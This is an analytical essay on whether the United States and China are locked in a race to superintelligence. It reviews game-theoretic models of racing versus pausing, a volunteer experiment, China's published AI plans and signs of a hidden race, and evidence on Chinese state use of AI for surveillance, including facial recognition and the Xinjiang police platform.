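A leader this far ahead can pause without trusting anyone. Even if the follower races, the leader wins 62% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. This supports Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to improve safety better than the model of Armstrong and colleagues does, since there a leader has to cut corners on safety until the follower gives up. But the leader in this example also accepts a 38% chance of losing, so it has to consider catastrophe quite a bit worse than defeat.

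The exact thresholds mean little because they change with the model's assumptions. If luck matters more (a σ of 0.2), the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners does less to secure victory. If σ stays at 0.1 but the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9. σ measures luck because somebody always wins in the model's formulas, but Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and suggest that such doubts favour a pause.

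The model's treatment of pausing is more of a problem. Two pausing states have the same chance of getting superintelligence as two racing ones, with no penalty for waiting. A real moratorium would delay any benefits of superintelligence and could not guarantee perfect safety, so a pause looks more attractive in the model than it would to a government.

Fear in only one state is also not enough to stop the race. If one of two equal states puts *C* at 5 and the other puts it at 1, both race. The state with the lower estimate races whatever the other does. The state with the higher estimate would join a mutual pause, but would pause alone only if it put *C* above 8.9. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs for later work.

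They do argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI poses risks to humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks at a British summit that November. This is good evidence that experts and voters are worried, but much weaker evidence that the people who would have to order a pause are.

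### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The view that both countries would like to stop racing but can't describes a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, points this out but disputes that reading of the race. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma instead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two equal states could be in either dilemma, depending on what they think of losing control.

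Despite its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, comes to much the same view. In its model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to reducing risks. If the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of going faster, both countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, likewise finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

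In the RAND model, however, it is certain that exactly one country will develop AGI. The two governments can affect how dangerous its arrival is but cannot prevent it, so they cannot choose a moratorium. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and risks. In practice, much of the diplomacy would aim at reaching that agreement.

### Watching and responding

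In the versions described so far, each side chooses once. Real competitors can watch each other for years, and each can speed up if the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that do this.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which this happens, and it may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. A constant hazard of 0.5 means about a 39% chance of disaster in one unit of time.

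Until a disaster, a firm's profits grow at the rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at the lower rate β as its rival's does. Two firms that both race therefore see their profits grow at α − β. If they both move along the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. So racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of profits and costs the two firms the hazard. They can sustain pacing from a level start at the threshold only if

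λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ_eff, the effective hazard, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, changing one.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A firm whose rival will race regardless makes a different comparison. If it slows down, it loses growth from its own capability and its rival does not slow down in return, so the hazard must exceed (1 − *g*)α, which is 1, before slowing down is worthwhile. That gives three regions:

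- Below 0.5, the firms race, and pacing cannot last.
- From 0.5 to 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable, and racing regardless of the danger is not.

The middle region is another trust dilemma. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. That is 0.005 less than it gets from racing, so it races too, and both firms end up with the worse result.

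Faster safety research makes this easier to avoid. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing adds less growth compared with pacing. Funding alignment research is an attractive policy because a government can do it without first reaching an agreement with its rival. However, the speed of safety research is fixed in the model. If alignment researchers need very capable models to work on, as some supporters of racing believe, slowing down would also slow safety research.

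Pacing requires the leader to give up its lead, which Aschenbrenner would dislike. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. The leader may continue for a while, but at some point it slows or stops to let the other firm catch up, and the two then proceed together. If the leader's capabilities are already too far above the threshold, firms would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up, so even those following the pacing strategy keep racing.

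In this model, two evenly matched firms can restrain each other because each knows that the other will speed up if it does, so close competitors are not always more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a close race is the most dangerous kind because each team makes only one decision before racing ahead.

### What a rival can hide

That threat works only if the firms can see each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing then builds a lead before its rival notices. The rival starts racing too late to remove that lead, and the firm that switched first earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

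The more dangerous racing is, the longer the lag the firms can tolerate. Suppose α, β, *g* and the discount rate are the same as in their example, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Their formula then allows pacing with a lag of up to about 0.6 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, and up to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. When the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short period of secrecy can make it unsustainable. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

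Here transparency makes restraint easier, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger. The difference comes from what the players can do with the information. In a final sprint, learning that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners. If there is still time to respond, being able to see a rival's work makes cheating less profitable. Someone who thinks that the race will last years should therefore want more openness than someone who thinks that it will end in one short burst. (Proposals for checking an agreement between the United States and China have to deal with the same lag.)

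Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, and suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to the United States and China. Some differences between states and firms would make restraint easier for states. In the model, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, and a government presumably cares whether its population survives.

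However, no lead in the model is ever decisive. A firm that discovers its rival has cheated loses some profit but can still race. If a few months of secret progress could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, its rival's threat to race afterwards would not deter it from cheating. The model is therefore a better guide for people who expect AI to change the balance of power gradually than for those who expect a sudden intelligence explosion.

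### How much the contest matters

Companies and states might go too fast for two reasons. They want to win, and they ignore some of the danger to others because they don't bear all the harm from the risks they take. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these reasons in a model of three competing laboratories.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if laboratories race and 69 months if they all follow a rule that sets the share of compute they may use to make models more capable. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule.

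These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the laboratories' eagerness to win so that they spend half their compute on capability research. In the model, over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk would disappear if nobody could gain by arriving ahead of the others. This figure depends on removing the contest before addressing the other cause, the laboratories' failure to account for the whole danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

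If this is even roughly right, making developers pay for the harm they might cause would leave much of the problem unsolved. When only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that the rule would bring. Gan also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. The United States and China each have several strong developers, so an American company would feel pressure to hurry even if China dropped out of the race.

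One result is that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that real publication comes late, leaves things out and helps foreign rivals. But similar logic would apply if two countries could instantly steal all of each other's AI secrets, because racing would then give neither a lead.

In Gan's model, delay helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. But some of the danger comes from having a powerful AI system in use, and each month of delay adds a month of that danger. If safety researchers learned little in the meantime, a slower transition would be riskier than a fast one. A supporter of racing who doubts that alignment research can achieve much before superintelligence exists could accept the rest of the mathematics and still want to go quickly.

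### An experiment with volunteers

These models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people actually did in a simple race.

The experiment grew out of a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues built seven years earlier in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback, and developers tend to copy whatever strategy has been doing well. If the race is short and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. When the risk is below 33%, developers as a group do better by being unsafe. When it is above 78%, they learn to be safe. In between, they would all be better off being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed only in this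 middle range.

For the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, put them in pairs and told them to act as competing technology companies. In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in every round. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared the prize if they were level.

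The winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of losing everything.

With a 60% maximum risk, two participants had good reason to cooperate. If both chose Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a race, each would finish with 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each would have 68 points but only a 40% chance of keeping them, for an expected score of about 27. Many people still chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

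Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, to predict how often those people chose Unsafe, but it did not.

The finding in the title comes from further, unplanned analyses of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their opponent's last choice. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level with their opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

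The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step that a person was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, and each step behind with correspondingly higher odds. But this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out first-round choices. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated relationship was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal. Because every participant faced a rival, the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful.

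The experiment's largest difference from the AI race is that its risk was private. Only a participant who won or tied could suffer the setback, and it did not harm the opponent. Someone who was hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe without risking the setback, and had no reason to worry about a reckless leader. If a superintelligence escaped human control, the loser of the race would suffer along with the winner. That shared danger makes restraint possible in the models of Roussel and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh, so the experiment does not test their main idea.

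The experiment gives a rough idea of how strongly people respond to one another's restraint. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, American restraint would have to lower the chance that China races from 90% to below 60%. If China's odds of racing changed by the same factor as the volunteers' odds of choosing Unsafe, the chance would fall only to about 83%. Governments that feared a shared disaster might respond more strongly than people playing for points, particularly if a treaty gave them a way to detect cheating, but no experiment has tested this yet.

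## China's stated aims and whether it is racing to superintelligence

Most arguments for an American race assume that China is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition would require the main aim of China's AI policy to be reaching AGI before anyone else. The Chinese government publishes long, detailed plans for AI, so outsiders can check what it has told its officials to do. The government badly wants to lead the world in AI, but its plans devote very little space to AGI.

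### The plan of 2017

China's ambition to lead became official policy with the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition and promised to build a "first-mover advantage". It also admitted that China lagged behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It set these targets:

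| By | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan is about $140 billion. Companies could reach these sums without AGI by selling speech recognition, factory robots and self-driving cars, which the plan covers. The State Council also wanted new university departments, AI supercomputing centres and a campaign to recruit top scientists from abroad.

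One research goal sounds like superintelligence because it concerns systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". But in these systems people and machines work together, and the goal is one item in a long list that also includes quantum computing and better sensors.

Whether the plan names AGI depends on the translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which appears in an item about mathematical models, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The specialists who translated the plan in 2017 wrote "common AI". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the phrase as an early sign that China was pursuing AGI, but also says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not go as far as using the term.

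### AI Plus

The most important policy since then is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus. It orders ministries and provincial governments to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so ordinary phone upgrades could presumably contribute a lot to meeting this target.

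The State Council promises more government spending, long-term capital and public procurement, but the passage on funding gives no amount. It wants breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and in the basic design of models, which anyone trying to build AGI would need. None of its targets mentions AGI or superintelligence, though.

AI Plus also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. This is moderate evidence against a race, since a government that thought a few months' lead would decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to encourage people to give their work away. The evidence is only moderate because sharing can also help a country that is behind, by attracting users and free improvements from outsiders.

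In July 2025, a month before AI Plus, China launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* describes both as continuing the 2017 strategy. In the diplomatic part of AI Plus, Beijing tells other countries that AI is an "international public good", that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing it, and that China will help poorer countries develop their own. This is a bid for influence, which China could make whether or not it is racing to superintelligence.

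### One phrase in a five-year plan

China's five-year plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives throughout the government. The legislature passed the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that it is the first since the United States restricted chip sales and since the current kind of AI became popular. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government has promised "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies. It quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers were mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States.

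China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a single phrase. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and swarms "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter that went through all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, describes this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a 2023 session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. The newsletter describes the wording as deliberately cautious, since it sets no date and favours no method. It also argues that the previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier science, while this one is mostly about putting it to use.

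The government is also cautious about computing power. It will conduct "feasibility studies" for very large computing clusters, let suitable regions expand their capacity "moderately", and try to make computing cheaper for small companies. The chapters on AI contain no budget. In a later chapter on public investment in general, the government says it wants to avoid "overly future-oriented construction". Feasibility studies can come before a crash programme, so the option remains open, but the plan does not include one.

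The economic forecasts have hardly changed either. At the meeting that passed the plan, the head of China's economic planning agency cited a projection that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council gave the same figure for related industries in 2017. The figures may not cover the same industries, but someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 would presumably have raised the estimate.

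The phrase about AGI may still matter more than its length suggests. In a forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter complains that giving AGI only half a sentence in 140 pages shows the planners don't understand what it would mean. Another replies that priorities in a five-year plan usually affect provincial leaders' promotions, so naming AGI there commits resources in a way the 2017 plan did not. If this is right, local programmes for "general AI" should multiply over the next few years. They will be hard to interpret, because local officials can satisfy an ambiguous phrase with almost any project that uses a large model.

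### Who in China is trying to build AGI

Some Chinese institutions are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Jamestown Foundation has the most detailed list of these efforts. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI, founded in 2020 to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and look for routes to AGI through robots and imitation of the brain. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

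That same month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation sees a single strategy in which selling and using AI everywhere earns money and public support, while frontier research gives China general intelligence that no foreigner can cut off. On this view, China's leaders do care about AGI, despite all the talk of factories and hospitals.

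This is a fair warning, but the Foundation counts too much as evidence that China is pursuing AGI. The contests it describes in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications of general AI, and AGI does not yet exist to be applied. It also treats a June 2025 ministry meeting about "general large models" in manufacturing as proof that AGI had entered national industrial strategy, though ordinary chatbots run on general large models too. The Beijing institute is much better evidence, because its stated goal is AGI in the strong sense. But a government can fund AGI research without trying to build AGI first, just as many governments fund research on nuclear fusion.

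Chinese companies are more open about their aims. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Earlier that year, Alibaba had promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as his company's aim.

These statements should not be taken as government policy, but they still matter. Executives have commercial reasons to talk about superintelligence, because it attracts investors and researchers. But the Chinese state builds computing centres, pays for research and expects companies such as Alibaba to turn the results into products. If those companies are heading for superintelligence, the state is helping them, whether or not the Politburo has considered it. China could therefore end up in a race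 that its government never decided to enter, and American companies put the US government in much the same position.

The defence publisher Janes reports that China's five-year plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. But an army can want better drones without believing in superintelligence, so the plan is better evidence of an arms race in military AI than of a race to AGI.

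### An American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this with approval. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, a subject that Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors took up in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026). Some of the lobbyists may believe what they say, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. Rendall and colleagues compare them with past groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competition, and exaggerated foreign threats.

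*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026) explains how American companies stand to gain from competition with China, which has become an argument for building more data centres and power stations and for regulating the leading developers lightly. OpenAI, for instance, has described AI as a race that the United States "can and must win".

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is only about a race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders have talked about international competition in AI since at least 2017, and the State Council itself used the phrase "first-mover advantage". Americans who say that China wants to beat the United States in AI are repeating what Chinese officials have said, but the published documents do not contain a plan to reach superintelligence first.

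Who invented the story also doesn't settle whether it is true, because if China were racing in secret, the talk about it would come mostly from foreigners. Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They cite a debate that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2025, "Is China racing to AGI?", and an October 2025 NBC News report about growing Chinese talk of superintelligence.

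China might also start racing later. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could provoke it, while Aschenbrenner expects the sight of American data centres to do so. American politicians can reduce the first danger by choosing their words better, but softer language will not help much with the second.

### Spreading AI instead of inventing it first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives another reason to doubt that the first country to build the best AI will win. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which can matter more than leading in the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding gives much of the credit to America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who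 brought machine tools into one industry after another.

A country with weaker AI can gain more from it if more of its companies use it. Suppose the best AI raises a company's output by 30%, and a follower's weaker AI raises it by 20%. If a third of companies use AI in the leading country and two-thirds do in the follower, the leader's economy grows by 10% and the follower's by about 13%.

The five-year plan follows this logic. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing is putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier innovation. Beijing may not succeed. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, and Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warns that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

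Ding's argument gives both governments a reason not to race. It is also the obvious explanation for why a government with large AI ambitions would write so much about hospitals, crop breeding and power grids. But he draws his evidence from technologies that took decades to spread. If a superintelligence could design weapons that made older armies useless within a year or two, the share of companies using AI would hardly matter. People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion will therefore think China is preparing for the wrong contest, and they should find it less threatening as long as its strategy stays the same.

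### Beijing's position in autumn 2026

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. According to Paraná in *Beijing Review*, a state-run magazine, they said the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". They agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to work together to prevent misuse of the technology. As reported, these statements implicitly reject the idea that one country must win, but they do not mention slowing down.

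Paraná writes that the word "race" hides how much the two countries' research and supply chains still depend on each other. He also thinks that using the word can help bring a race about by creating a security dilemma. His article is an opinion piece, not an official statement, but it gives some indication of what Beijing is willing to print for foreign readers. He considers AI too important for competition to soften, and he doesn't ask for a pause. He wants the two governments to warn each other about incidents, talk about cyber risks and agree on where people must stay in control.

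This fits what Chinese officials have been saying at home. At the March meeting, the industry minister said AI must "remain under the control of people". In the EUCLERA translation, the government promises to manage AI's risks from development to use, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the only specific dangers the planners name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Beijing's stated policy is to regulate AI while using as much of it as possible.

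China trails the United States in AI, so it has reasons both to want a slowdown and to resist one. If both countries stopped where they are, the American lead would become permanent. If only the leader slowed down, as in the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, China would catch up. Beijing might therefore welcome American restraint but refuse to copy it, even if it has no plan to race. Americans could easily take that refusal as proof that China is racing.

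### How to recognise a hidden race

Public plans are good evidence that China is not racing openly. The government uses them to move thousands of officials and companies, and it cannot do that with a goal it keeps to itself. They are much weaker evidence against a secret project, which would need only a few laboratories and a cautious public plan as cover. Other signs would be more useful:

| What to watch | If China is racing in secret | If it is not |
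|---|---|---|
| Its best AI chips | Most go to one or two training sites | Many companies and regions share them |
| American chips on sale | It buys all it can get | It may refuse some to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Leading researchers | Several stop publishing at about the same time | They publish and change jobs as before |
| Its strongest models | Developers keep them from customers | Developers sell them or give them away |

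The location of China's best chips can be much stronger evidence of a secret race than its official plans. In an invented example, an analyst puts the chance of a secret race at 20%. She would expect a cautious five-year plan 70% of the time if there were a secret race and 90% of the time if there were not, so reading such a plan should lower her estimate only to about 16%. She then learns that a large share of China's best chips has gone to one unexplained site. If she would expect this in 60% of secret races and only 5% of the time otherwise, her estimate should rise to about 70%.

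Spending is a poor indicator of whether China is racing to superintelligence, because China could easily hide the money. It spends 2.8% of its economic output on research and development, or about 3.9 trillion yuan a year. A secret project that cost as much as Alibaba's investment would add only about 3% to that. Chips are scarcer, and a project that took hundreds of thousands of them would leave Chinese companies short. American export controls also cause shortages, so an analyst would have to work out where the chips had gone.

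Most public signs so far suggest that China is not secretly racing to superintelligence. The government wants to spread computing power across regions and small companies, and Chinese developers still publish many of their strongest models. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 4 closed could be an early sign of a secret race, but companies also close models to get customers to pay. If more Chinese laboratories close their models, it will matter whether they keep selling access to the best ones, because a company has to do so to earn revenue, whereas a state seeking a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to keep them to itself.

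## How the Chinese state uses AI for surveillance, censorship, espionage and the military

People who want the United States to win the race often point to how the Chinese government already treats its own citizens. There is now a good deal of evidence about how that government uses AI, and much of what it does is as bad as they say. But most of its known uses of AI needed only older systems or models that anyone can download. That weakens one argument for keeping the best chips and models from China, which is that doing so would stop such abuses.

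### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence on whether AI helps an authoritarian government stay in control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economics study of facial recognition in China. It examines whether police buy the technology in response to unrest, whether it then reduces unrest, and how the sales affect the companies that make it.

The study used news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, ranging from street protests to threats of a boycott. It also used a finance ministry database of nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

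Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest. If a prefecture (a city and the area around it) had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next. This doesn't prove that the unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for its police. To address this, Beraja and colleagues predicted each prefecture's unrest from its weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. When they used predicted instead of actual unrest, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

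It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much unrest rose in different places during weather that usually brings it. Where police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition than average, such weather added about a quarter less unrest than in an average prefecture. The reduction was half or more where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no difference.

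This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. Facial recognition used by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities buying more technology. But police chose what to buy, and they may have taken other measures at the same time. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The unrest counts also come from news reports, and a government that is good at preventing protests may be good at suppressing coverage of them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that they get similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

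The companies gained too. In the two years after its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (49%) than it otherwise would have. Some of these were for commercial customers such as shops. A contract brings in money, and it can also give a company access to police data, such as video from street cameras, to train other products. Companies with these contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though exports remained rare. Beraja and colleagues found only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

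They describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases strengthen the AI industry. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. Still, anyone who hopes that dictatorship will stifle Chinese innovation should find the result discouraging, because here repression paid for some of the innovation. (The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before the current generation of language models.)

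### Who buys Chinese surveillance technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies.

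| Buyer | From China | From the United States | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracy or autocracy | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Democracies buy more surveillance technology overall, partly because they are richer. But China's sales lean towards less democratic governments, unlike American sales or China's other high-technology exports. Compared with those other exports, a weak democracy or autocracy is 22 percentage points more likely than a strong democracy to buy surveillance AI from China.

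Less democratic governments are also more likely to buy surveillance technology from China in years of unrest, as police inside China do. Strong democracies show no such pattern. Beraja and colleagues find that elections tend to become less fair around the time of these purchases. This doesn't show that the technology made them less fair, because a ruler frightened by protests may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

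The deals vary a lot and include a Huawei "safe city" system in Laos, a German company's security equipment for a bridge in China, and an Israeli company's sale to Brazil's federal police. The records come largely from company announcements and news reports, and American companies may keep quiet about sales to dictators. When Beraja and colleagues left out the American deals and repeated their comparisons between China and other exporters, they got very similar results.

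Holding back Chinese AI may protect people in other countries less than some hope. In the table, China accounts for only about a quarter of the deals with weak democracies and autocracies. If Chinese companies left the market, many of these governments could buy from somebody else, although perhaps at a higher price or with less help setting the systems up.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

China's harshest use of surveillance technology has been in Xinjiang, the north-western region home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, explains how police there decided whom to investigate. The organisation had obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used to send information to a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and to receive orders from it. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered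 the app.

Officers used the app to record personal details, down to the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres, and linked them to the person's identity card number. They also reported anything suspicious and investigated people whom the platform had flagged. The list of suspicious behaviour was long. It included:

- using any of 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp;
- using more electricity than normal;
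- carrying a phone registered to someone else;
- leaving one's registered area without police permission;
- often avoiding the front door.

The app also told officers to investigate people whose relatives had a new phone number or links abroad. The police sent some of those flagged to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

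Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the things the app treated as suspicious had no clear relationship to terrorism, although the authorities said that their systems targeted terrorists "with precision". The app did prompt officers to look for terrorist material on phones, but Human Rights Watch thinks finding real terrorists was not a central purpose of the platform.

Much of this did not require advanced AI. A computer can check whether a phone is registered to the person carrying it by comparing two records. Officers collected a lot of the information by visiting people at home and asking. The app scored officers on how well they completed these tasks, so it monitored the police as well. Cameras and checkpoints used facial recognition, but the platform was powerful mainly because the state could collect data on everyone and lock people up without a trial. Human Rights Watch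 did not connect to the platform's servers, so it could not see exactly how they processed the data. The servers may have used more machine learning than the app did.

The platform did not have to be accurate, either. A bank would lose customers if its software wrongly froze thousands of accounts, but the police in Xinjiang faced no such pressure to fix mistakes, so even a crude system could do a lot of harm. Official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", which suggests to Human Rights Watch that the authorities wanted to detain as many of the people they distrusted as possible.

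### What language models add

Governments can use facial recognition to identify people at a protest, and language models to read and reply to what people write about it in any major language. Much of the public evidence that Chinese officials want to use language models in this way comes from OpenAI's reports on some of the accounts it has banned for breaking its rules.

In February 2025, OpenAI described an operation selling a tool that supposedly sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The operators used ChatGPT to fix the tool's code and write sales material.

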